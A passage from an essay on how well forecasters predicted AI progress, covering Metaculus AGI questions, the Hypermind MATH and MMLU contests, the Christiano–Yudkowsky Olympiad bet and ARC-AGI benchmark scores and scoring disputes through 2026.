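Many critics think the criteria have little to do with what people now mean by general AI. All four tasks are short, so a system could complete them and still be unable to do a month of office work. A system might also do most office work before anyone tests it on an Atari game. The LessWrong user rocket argues that to fool an expert judge, an AI must reach human level even in its weakest area, by which time it will probably be far beyond people in the others. An AI would pass a five-minute chat with untrained judges too early to mark the arrival of "weak" general AI and, if rocket is right, would pass a strict Turing test too late.

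Some critics also suspect that forecasters ignore the criteria and predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by their own definition. The page's presentation encourages this, since in December 2024 its web address still contained the words "artificial general intelligence", although the title used "weakly general". Some visitors also didn't take the question very seriously. Users can vote on "key factors" that might affect the date, and in October 2025 the two most popular were a Chinese war with Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. A sensible suggestion about AI agents reliably completing more than 50 steps had one vote. These votes don't enter the forecast, so they are weak evidence about the forecasters.

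A better check would be to compare the question with Metaculus's stricter one on "general AI", which also requires a robot to assemble a model car. Between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, the median for the stricter question moved more than two and a half years, from June 2033 to November 2030, while the median for the weak question moved six weeks. This suggests that forecasters distinguish carefully between the two texts, but the time left until the median date roughly halved for both questions, as one would expect if people were adjusting a single idea of AGI. The medians alone can't show which explanation is right. Metaculus could learn more by asking the same people when they would call a system generally intelligent, and seeing how often that date differs from their forecast.

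Defenders of the question reply that it can be scored only if its text stays fixed. If AI passes the four tests in 2027, someone who in 2020 expected that to happen around 2051 will have been badly wrong. If Metaculus replaced the tests with harder ones now, that error would disappear, and the forecaster would get credit for an answer to a different question. It is also reasonable to expect users of a forecasting site to read the criteria.

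Looser wording also causes problems. The market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 was to resolve yes if industry experts agreed that it had arrived, and one trader refused to bet, saying that such experts are biased. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Both companies have a large stake in the matter, and AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition or a test.

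However, a question with a fixed text can be scored only while someone can still apply that text. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on a contest that no longer took place. Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, so its five forecasters got no score. The main question avoids this because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but the result depends on how the administrators interpret those words. The defenders are right that Metaculus should leave the text alone to protect existing forecasts, but that doesn't justify continuing to use the median as a measure of how close general AI is. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, does use Metaculus's AGI forecasts this way, with a warning about the definition, because they fit a broader decline in expert estimates.

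### Reading a change in the median

The date on which the question resolves can be written as

R = C + D

where C is the date on which some single system is first able to meet all four criteria, and D is the delay until somebody demonstrates this to Metaculus's satisfaction. A new model mostly changes what forecasters believe about C. An argument about SAT exams in training data, or about how well informed a judge must be, can change D by years. Metaculus publishes only the forecast for R, so a reader who sees the median move doesn't know which of the two has changed.

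The delay in staging a demonstration could by itself keep the forecast date about two years away. A forecaster might be certain that a suitable system already exists, but think there is a 30% chance each year that someone will stage an acceptable demonstration. The chance that the question is still unresolved after t years is then 0.7ᵗ, which falls to one half after about 23 months. If a year passes without a demonstration, the forecaster's median date will again be about 23 months away. Anyone who read that date as a prediction about AI ability would conclude that progress had stalled, even though the forecaster believes the ability already exists.

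In June 2026 the middle half of the community forecast ran from November 2026 to March 2032, a wider range than this forecaster's, which would have run from about April 2027 to May 2030. The community probably included some people who expected the question to resolve within months, and others who thought the wording would delay resolution much longer or who still doubted that systems were good enough.

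The median also moves later simply because time passes without a resolution. In December 2024, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve by 10 September 2025, and by the end of August almost all of that period had passed. Removing that 25% and scaling up the remaining probabilities in proportion would put the new median at the old 62.5% point (25% plus half of the remaining 75%), around the start of 2028. The actual median on 31 August was April 2027, four months later than in December but well before 2028. Either forecasters had seen news that made them expect an earlier resolution, or many of them had not updated their old predictions.

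Between June and the second half of 2026, the median forecast date moved almost ten months earlier. Better AI systems are the obvious explanation, but a more lenient reading of one clause in the question could have had the same effect. To distinguish between these explanations, Metaculus would need a separate forecast for each criterion and another for whether anyone will run all four tests on the same system.

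### A benchmark for one-year questions

Metaculus once proposed basing forecasts of general AI on an annual test instead. Each year it would give the most general systems available a new set of tasks that their developers had not seen, which would make it harder to train a system for the test. The scores would measure generality numerically and be sensitive enough to separate even weak systems. Forecasters would answer questions that lasted one year, so they would get feedback annually rather than waiting for a date that might be decades away.

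New tasks would bring back the problem of comparing scores across different tests. The organisers could reduce it by also giving the new tasks to the previous year's systems, if those systems were still available.

The main objection in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion was about safety. One commenter feared that a well-publicised benchmark would encourage developers to chase higher scores and so speed up AI progress. The commenter said at least three other people connected with the research organisation Rethink Priorities weakly agreed. Metaculus called the concern valid and said it should consider the consequences carefully and consult disinterested parties before going ahead.

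The annual event doesn't appear to have taken place, though parts of the idea survive in other projects. Metaculus and a student AI safety group at Harvard launched a series of questions about how AI models would perform in 2025 on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. These questions are short-lived, as Metaculus wanted, but they use fixed tests that developers can prepare for. Metaculus also started quarterly tournaments, each with $30,000 in prizes, in which AI systems forecast real events and the organisers compare them with the best human forecasters. Nobody can train on the answers, because the events haven't happened yet. But the tournaments measure only forecasting skill, so a system could win one without being able to play Montezuma's Revenge or do much else.

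## Forecasts of MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad

A question about the best score on one benchmark by one date is much easier to settle than Metaculus's question about four tests. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest made up mostly of such questions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four dates. With 60 to 70 participants, that averaged about $20 per person for each date.

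Steinhardt's group had released one of the benchmarks, MATH, earlier that year. It consists of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, with no answer choices to pick from. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, computer-science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it. The best AI system scored 6.9%, and MATH's creators had warned that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew. The other three benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video; and a version of the image collection CIFAR-10 with pictures slightly altered to mislead the system.

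| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% credible interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

The forecasters had expected MATH to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the 2022 result was almost what they had predicted for 2025. Steinhardt had found even their 2025 forecast surprisingly high. Progress on altered images was slower than expected, which worried him because resistance to such alterations is a safety property, whereas the other three benchmarks measure capabilities.

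If the 90% intervals had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the probability of two or more misses would have been 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4(0.1)(0.9³), or about 5%. But the results weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence of a mistake than the number of misses.

Low pay or a lack of skill might not be why the forecasts were too low. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The score of 50.3%, reached four years earlier, was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

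### The second year

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published them with his reasons in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). They came out of a one-hour meeting with his research group. For MATH he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. If the score kept rising at its average pace since March 2021, it would reach about 85% by June 2023.
2. On other benchmarks, progress had usually slowed after the first big jump. At 60% of the earlier pace, the score would be 71%.
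3. The record-holder, Google's Minerva, left room for technical improvements, such as a better way of choosing among many generated answers. If a large company pursued them, a gain of 21 points seemed likely, which also gave 71%.
4. Large language-model papers were rare enough to leave a 12% chance of no significant progress.
5. He had underestimated progress before, and the Metaculus median was 74%, so he raised his own median from 71% to 73%.

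His median for MMLU was 82%. He noted that Minerva did much better on the scientific subjects than DeepMind's Chinchilla, which held the MMLU record. A system with the strengths of both would already score 74.2%.

| Forecast made in July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt, median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus, median | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
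| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had and that Hypermind had done worst. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside the range they thought plausible. They also had an extra month, during which they could read Steinhardt's public argument that their MMLU forecast was too low.

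Because Steinhardt had published his reasons, he could check them as well as his numbers. He had been right that MMLU would improve mainly through larger general-purpose models. For MATH he had listed most of the real sources of improvement, but he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more text. He had also assumed that each new system would build on the last, but the new record-holder, a version of GPT-4, had trained on much less specialised mathematical text than Minerva. He could use both lessons on any later benchmark, whereas if he had published just his median of 73%, he would have learned only that it was 3.4 points too high.

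### Rules that decided results

Google published Minerva's MATH score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, which Steinhardt calls a coincidence. The previous best score was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Commentators might then have concluded that forecasters overestimate AI, even though the technology would have been the same. A forecast of when the score will first pass 50% is far less sensitive to the publication date, because a day's delay changes the answer by one day.

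Hypermind's website also limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later estimated a 40% chance that without the limit his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit could therefore explain the miss on MMLU but probably not the much larger one on MATH, though he made these estimates after he knew the results.

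A dispute about calculators began in August 2023, when researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs. The result came too late for the June 2023 question but could have affected the next one. In the comments on Steinhardt's review, a member of the team that had collected the human scores said that such results did not count, because contestants may not use calculators in the original competitions and a program can solve many of the problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Another reader could find no such rule in the text of the Metaculus question. The MATH team had announced the rule in early 2022, in a comment under a different question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

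Steinhardt seems to have overlooked the rule. In his 2022 forecast, he listed calculators as a possible source of higher scores and gave a roughly 50% chance that someone would try them if a company worked on mathematics that year. He was also responsible for deciding any ambiguous case on MATH, which he called "a bit sketchy". In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for June 2024 was 83%. With calculators, AI had passed that score ten months early, but the best score without them was still 69.6%.

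Another rule, which excluded some training data, lowered the 2023 result. The paper that reported the 69.6% also described a way of selecting the best of many answers that added about 10 points, but the organisers could not count it because the researchers had trained it on excluded data. At about 80%, the result would have been near the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st, and he would have concluded that he was still too cautious.

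### The persuasion tournament

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored a larger group, the 169 people who took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. They included superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of these were about AI capabilities, including one on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension with long texts.

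| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A score can fall anywhere on a scale, so the first three rows presumably give the probability of a result at least as high as the real one. For unbiased forecasters, these probabilities should average about 50%, because half of all results should fall above their median forecast and half below. The experts averaged 30% across the three benchmarks and the superforecasters averaged 12%. By this standard, the experts did well on QuALITY and underestimated progress only moderately on the other two, while the superforecasters clearly underestimated it.

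Steinhardt had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier with weaker evidence. The tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, so in 2023 he could only compare its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. He also noticed that in the first stage the superforecasters set their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached, though they later raised it. Steinhardt quotes one participant who cited the first Hypermind results as a warning "to not underestimate future progress".

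The superforecasters did poorly on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in some technologies, such as cheap hydrogen from renewable power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms over the 38 questions, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

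This gives little support for extrapolating benchmark scores in a straight line. In the summer of 2021, MATH had hardly any trend to extrapolate. A year later, extending the average pace since March 2021 gave a forecast of 85% for June 2023, which was more than 15 points too high, and a perfect score before the end of 2023. The no-change rule would have been even less accurate, leaving the score at 50.3% indefinitely. Steinhardt's forecast came closer because he began with the trend and then looked up how much progress had slowed on other benchmarks after their first jump.

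### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students with six new problems, each worth seven points. Unlike with MATH, nobody can train on the problems beforehand, but their difficulty varies from year to year.

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve, and they looked for an event to which they gave different probabilities. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the four Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky had said at least 16%.

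Christiano also wrote down what he would conclude. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would change nothing. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit for a gold medal, because he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

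If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. This asymmetry is reasonable because both expected no gold medal, so its absence would hardly have distinguished their views.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced that their systems had reached the gold-medal standard. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reproduces the announcement in which OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. The programmer Simon Willison reported that both systems scored 35 out of 42, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. Only six of the 630 human contestants solved the sixth problem completely. Christiano accepted that the forecast had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour.

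The table compares the two men with the tournament groups, although their questions were not worded identically. The last column is the logarithmic score, log₂(1/p), where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 |

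All four have similarly bad Brier scores. The superforecasters do clearly worse than the rest on the logarithmic score, because it heavily penalises giving a near-zero probability to an event that then happens. Yudkowsky's forecast was not good in absolute terms on either score, since he too had committed only to a probability well below one half.

Even so, the research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medal may reveal little about how fast AI was improving. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. The systems had just enough points for gold, so they might have missed it if one of the first five problems had been harder. Before the contest, Epoch AI had warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that medals are an unreliable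 measure, because the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do, and people and machines find different problems hard.

Epoch AI's argument does not excuse the low forecasts. If systems could already solve problems of this difficulty, they needed only an exam with enough of them to win gold. Christiano foresaw this in 2022, remarking that with four attempts, one of the exams would quite probably be easy for a machine. The forecasters were wrong about gold, but anyone who had followed AI's results on other hard problems had little reason in July 2025 to change their estimate of its ability.

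An open-source requirement kept another Olympiad question from resolving. The original proposal for an AI Olympiad challenge required developers to publish their system as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and made his forecast about technical ability instead. Metaculus kept the requirement in *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), and OpenAI's and Google's systems were not open source. An earlier Metaculus median for the question was July 2026, and after the two gold-level results it was 15 August 2026. The results were a major surprise to forecasters, but they apparently left this forecast almost unchanged because it depended on a company's decision to release a system as well as on what systems could do.

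### Scores that stopped moving

Before the Hypermind contest, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now known as Coefficient Giving, commissioned a much broader set of questions from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, the economic indicators.

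Prieto does not say how many of the other 42 questions were void and how many were not yet due. Some were certainly not due, since some of the questions concerned dates six or more years ahead. The number that failed because researchers had abandoned a benchmark is therefore unknown.

The 69 questions that did resolve are more informative on this point. Of these, 32 concerned benchmarks, and in 15 of the 32, progress fell in the most optimistic quarter of the forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect about eight. None of the other 37 questions had such a result. Many of the misses happened because forecasters expected the current record to stand. On COCO, a test of finding objects in images, they put half of their probability for June 2021 between 57.3 and 57.6, although no website forced them to be so precise. A new paper then raised the record to 58.7.

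On some older benchmarks, by contrast, progress was slower than forecasters expected. The best result on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94% in June 2021, January 2022 and February 2023. Forecasters had expected 91.85% for February 2023. On WikiSQL, where a system turns questions into database queries, the record was 87.8% in both June 2021 and February 2023, against a forecast of 91.6%. The records on two language-modelling tests also did not change between January 2022 and February 2023.

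ChatGPT appeared during those months, so language technology is unlikely to have stood still. Most likely, researchers had stopped trying to set records on these tests or had stopped reporting them, though the figures alone don't rule out that they tried and failed. All of these questions count as unambiguously resolved, but the forecasters' errors on them probably reflect what researchers chose to work on more than what AI could do. A forecaster who took the WikiSQL result at face value would have expected slower progress just before GPT-4 came out, whereas a void question would not have misled them.

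Metaculus's average score in this tournament was only slightly better than chance and well below its average for other questions of the same kind. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus commented on Prieto's article that this comparison was somewhat unfair, because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. However, Prieto had found no sign that forecasts did worse when the gap between closing and resolution was longer.

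### Whether forecasters learned

The Hypermind crowd's error on MATH fell from 37.6 points in the first year to 5.5 in the second, using its medians from July 2022. Its error on MMLU grew from 10.4 to 13.9 points. Much of the improvement on MATH was automatic, since everyone now knew that the score could not end below 50.3%. On MMLU the crowd had updated its starting point but still assumed slow progress. It expected a gain of five points in a year, although Chinchilla alone had raised the record by 7.5 points within four months.

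Steinhardt's own record is more encouraging. In 2021 he found the crowd's MATH forecasts too bold, but a year later he deliberately raised his estimates and did well on both tests. He warns that two questions are a small sample. He also thinks experts did better in this round partly because people who choose to register a forecast are more likely to be right, and partly because a written forecast takes more effort than a casual remark. The groups that did well in 2023 were largely made up of different people from those who did badly in 2022, so the comparison does not show that individual forecasters learned.

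Lessons from benchmarks also did not carry over to all other forecasts. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI researchers surveyed in mid-2022, at about the time of the MATH surprise, expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. In the persuasion tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term existential risks, so accuracy on MATH does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

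The next few years could have provided a cleaner test of whether forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks. In 2023 Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated it up to then, but thought that forecasters had probably already become bolder. Mühlbacher responded by opening a Metaculus question on whether the underestimation would continue, and noted that forecasters might now overcorrect after reading Prieto's analysis. Answering the question requires benchmarks on which scores can still rise by a surprising amount. MMLU already had little room left in 2023, and although MATH scores could still rise by about 30 points, AI systems had gained most of those points by the start of 2025.

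### Forecasts near the ceiling

Barnett's question about the best MATH score by 2025 resolved at 94.8%, and the last community forecast was 95%. On MMLU, the final median in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, against a result of 86.4%. Only forecasts made well before the result are evidence of foresight, because someone who looks up the current record shortly before a question closes can do as well as these final forecasts did. GPT-4's MMLU score, for example, had been public for months by the question's June 2023 date.

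Even forecasts made years in advance become hard to judge when scores approach the maximum. In July 2022 the Metaculus median for MMLU in June 2025 was 93%. The website LLM Stats lists OpenAI's o1 at 91.8% and its later GPT-5 at 92.5%, so the forecast was wrong by only about a point. But 93% is roughly the test's practical ceiling, so the small error is little evidence of how well forecasters judged the pace of progress. The remaining difference may also be meaningless, because Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, found that developers often produce their MMLU scores in inconsistent ways that make them hard to compare.

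Counting errors instead of correct answers recovers some of the lost information. Suppose one forecaster expects AI systems to halve their errors in a year and another expects a cut of nine tenths. If the current score is 80%, they will predict 90% and 98%, which are easy to tell apart. If it is 96%, they will predict 98% and 99.6%, and a few faulty questions could determine which forecast seems right.

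In July 2022, the Metaculus forecast for MATH was 88% by June 2025, but AI had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025. The forecast was less than seven points too low, but it implied more than twice as many errors as the best system made. The best systems' error rate fell from 49.7% to 30.4% in the year to June 2023, a factor of 1.6, and then to 5.2% over the next year and a half, a factor of about 3.2 per year. Progress slowed slightly when measured in points per year, but sped up when measured by the factor by which the error rate fell each year. Neither measure is the correct one, because the last problems to be solved may be much harder than the first, or may be badly written. Forecasters who state in advance which measure they will use can't pick the more flattering one afterwards.

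Old forecasts can remain useful after researchers have moved to other tests, provided someone scores them. The 2021 prediction of 52% on MATH in 2025 was wrong by more than 40 points, and introducing a harder benchmark doesn't change that error. Metaculus's follow-up question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed on 29 June 2025 and was still unresolved after its scheduled resolution date of 29 August. New forecasts of the final few points are much less useful. Organisers who want to keep learning from a benchmark could ask when a system will first reach 50%, 80% and 90%, since a predicted date can be wrong by years even when the score can no longer rise.

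## ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3

A forecaster can also compare how long AI systems take to reach 50% or 90% on successive benchmarks. The ARC-AGI series suits this comparison because its three versions have known launch dates and share a designer and a stated aim. The designer is François Chollet, an AI researcher who in 2024 co-founded the nonprofit that now runs the tests, the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize).

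### Puzzles, harder puzzles and games

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids made of coloured cells. In a simple puzzle, each input might contain several scattered shapes, and each output might show only the largest one, recoloured red. The solver has to work out the rule from these examples and draw the output for a new input. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, not language or school knowledge.

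Chollet published the first version in 2019 with a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC Prize summarises the paper's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills on unknown tasks. By this definition, a program that plays Go superbly after millions of practice games is highly skilled but not necessarily very intelligent. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule so that memorised solutions to other puzzles should be of little use.

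Large language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years, going from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). Specialised programs did better. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper for the third version, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest reached about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best contest entry had reached 53.5%, using a model that kept training during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for training.

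ARC-AGI-2 followed on 24 March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules that have several steps or depend on what a symbol stands for, and the average time people needed per puzzle rose from about 30 seconds to 300. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for language models without extended reasoning and single-digit scores for the public reasoning systems. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. When OpenAI released o3 the next month, a high-effort run returned answers to only 15 of the 120 puzzles, and about one was right. ARC Prize asked people not to report results from such partial runs, which it considered an upper bound at best.

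ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has up to five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games wait for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize chose the new format because of what it saw when testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, and that developers could, deliberately or not, cover most of the possible puzzles by training on millions of generated ones. For ARC-AGI-3, it released 25 games and kept 110 back. Half of those are a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, whose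 developers could in principle record the games. The other half are a fully private set for the competition.

### What counts as 100%

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games, with ten people per game, and accepted a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The 100% is therefore the share of games that at least two testers could complete, not the score of a typical person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48%.

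The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level,

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished that level. A cap stops an unusually short solution from earning much more than full marks. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking costs nothing, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, since only moves in the game count.

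The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. An AI that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%.

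This scoring method partly explains why no leading model reached 1% at launch. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, with three times the baseline number of actions, would score 1/15 × 1/9, or 0.7%. A model that finished every game with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%. The squared penalty and the heavy weight on late levels make the usual slow start of a new benchmark look even slower.

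### Scores from 2020 to 2026

The table lists the main results. Those for late 2025 come from a review by ARC Prize (2025), and those for December 2026 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The GPT-6 Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

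| Date | Version | System | Test set | Harness or method | Score | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Contest winner | private | program search | about 20% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| 2024 | 1 | Best contest entry | private | training during the test | 53.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Dec 2024 | 1 | o3 | semi-private | none | 75.7% | within $10,000 | Willison |
| Dec 2024 | 1 | o3, 172 times the computation | semi-private | none | 87.5% | over the limit | Willison |
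| Apr 2025 | 2 | o3, high effort | semi-private | none | 6% at most (partial run) | – | ARC Prize |
| Dec 2025 | 2 | NVARC, contest winner | private | offline contest | 24.0% | $0.20 per task | ARC Prize |
| Dec 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | semi-private | none | 37.6% | $2.20 per task | ARC Prize |
| Dec 2025 | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | semi-private | repeated checking and revision | 54% | about $30 per task | ARC Prize |
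| Mar 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | semi-private | official | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | official | 7.8% | – | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% | – | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | official | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| Sept 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 per run | ARC Prize |
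| Sept 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 per run | ARC Prize |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | Standard | 81.2% | – | Faisal |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | Standard | 70.3% | – | Faisal |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | Provider Adapter | 100% | – | Faisal |
| Dec 2026 | 2 | Fields Model, contest winner | private | offline contest | 91.25% | within contest limits | Faisal |
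| Dec 2026 | 3 | Tufa Labs, contest winner | private | offline contest | 72.56% | within contest limits | Faisal |

The three ARC-AGI-2 scores from December 2025 show how much the "best score" depends on cost. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the contest limited each entry to about $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. Poetiq spent about seventy times as much per task. A forecast of the best ARC-AGI-2 score at the end of 2025 could therefore have resolved at 24%, 37.6% or 54%, depending on the question's rules.

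ARC Prize announced the 2026 contest results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*. Four teams passed 85%. The contest systems run without internet access, so they couldn't send the puzzles to a larger commercial model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another competitor's comparable system. It used an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics processors, and scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard in twelve hours.

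### The harness dispute

In March 2026, ARC Prize decided to test models without a harness for official ARC-AGI-3 scores, giving each the same three-line prompt and no tools. The rule resulted from an experiment in which ARC Prize hired researchers to write harnesses for three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with a harness made for these games mostly reflect the ingenuity of the people who wrote it.

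Critics attacked the rule within a day or so. The company Symbolica had reported 36% on the public games with its own harness. In the user lairv's forum thread *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, one commenter called the restriction arbitrary because ARC Prize had never defined what was valid. The complaint has some merit, because "no harness" meant a very simple harness, since some program has to send the model each new grid and decide how much of the past to include.

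OpenAI made the same point with measurements in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. It found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

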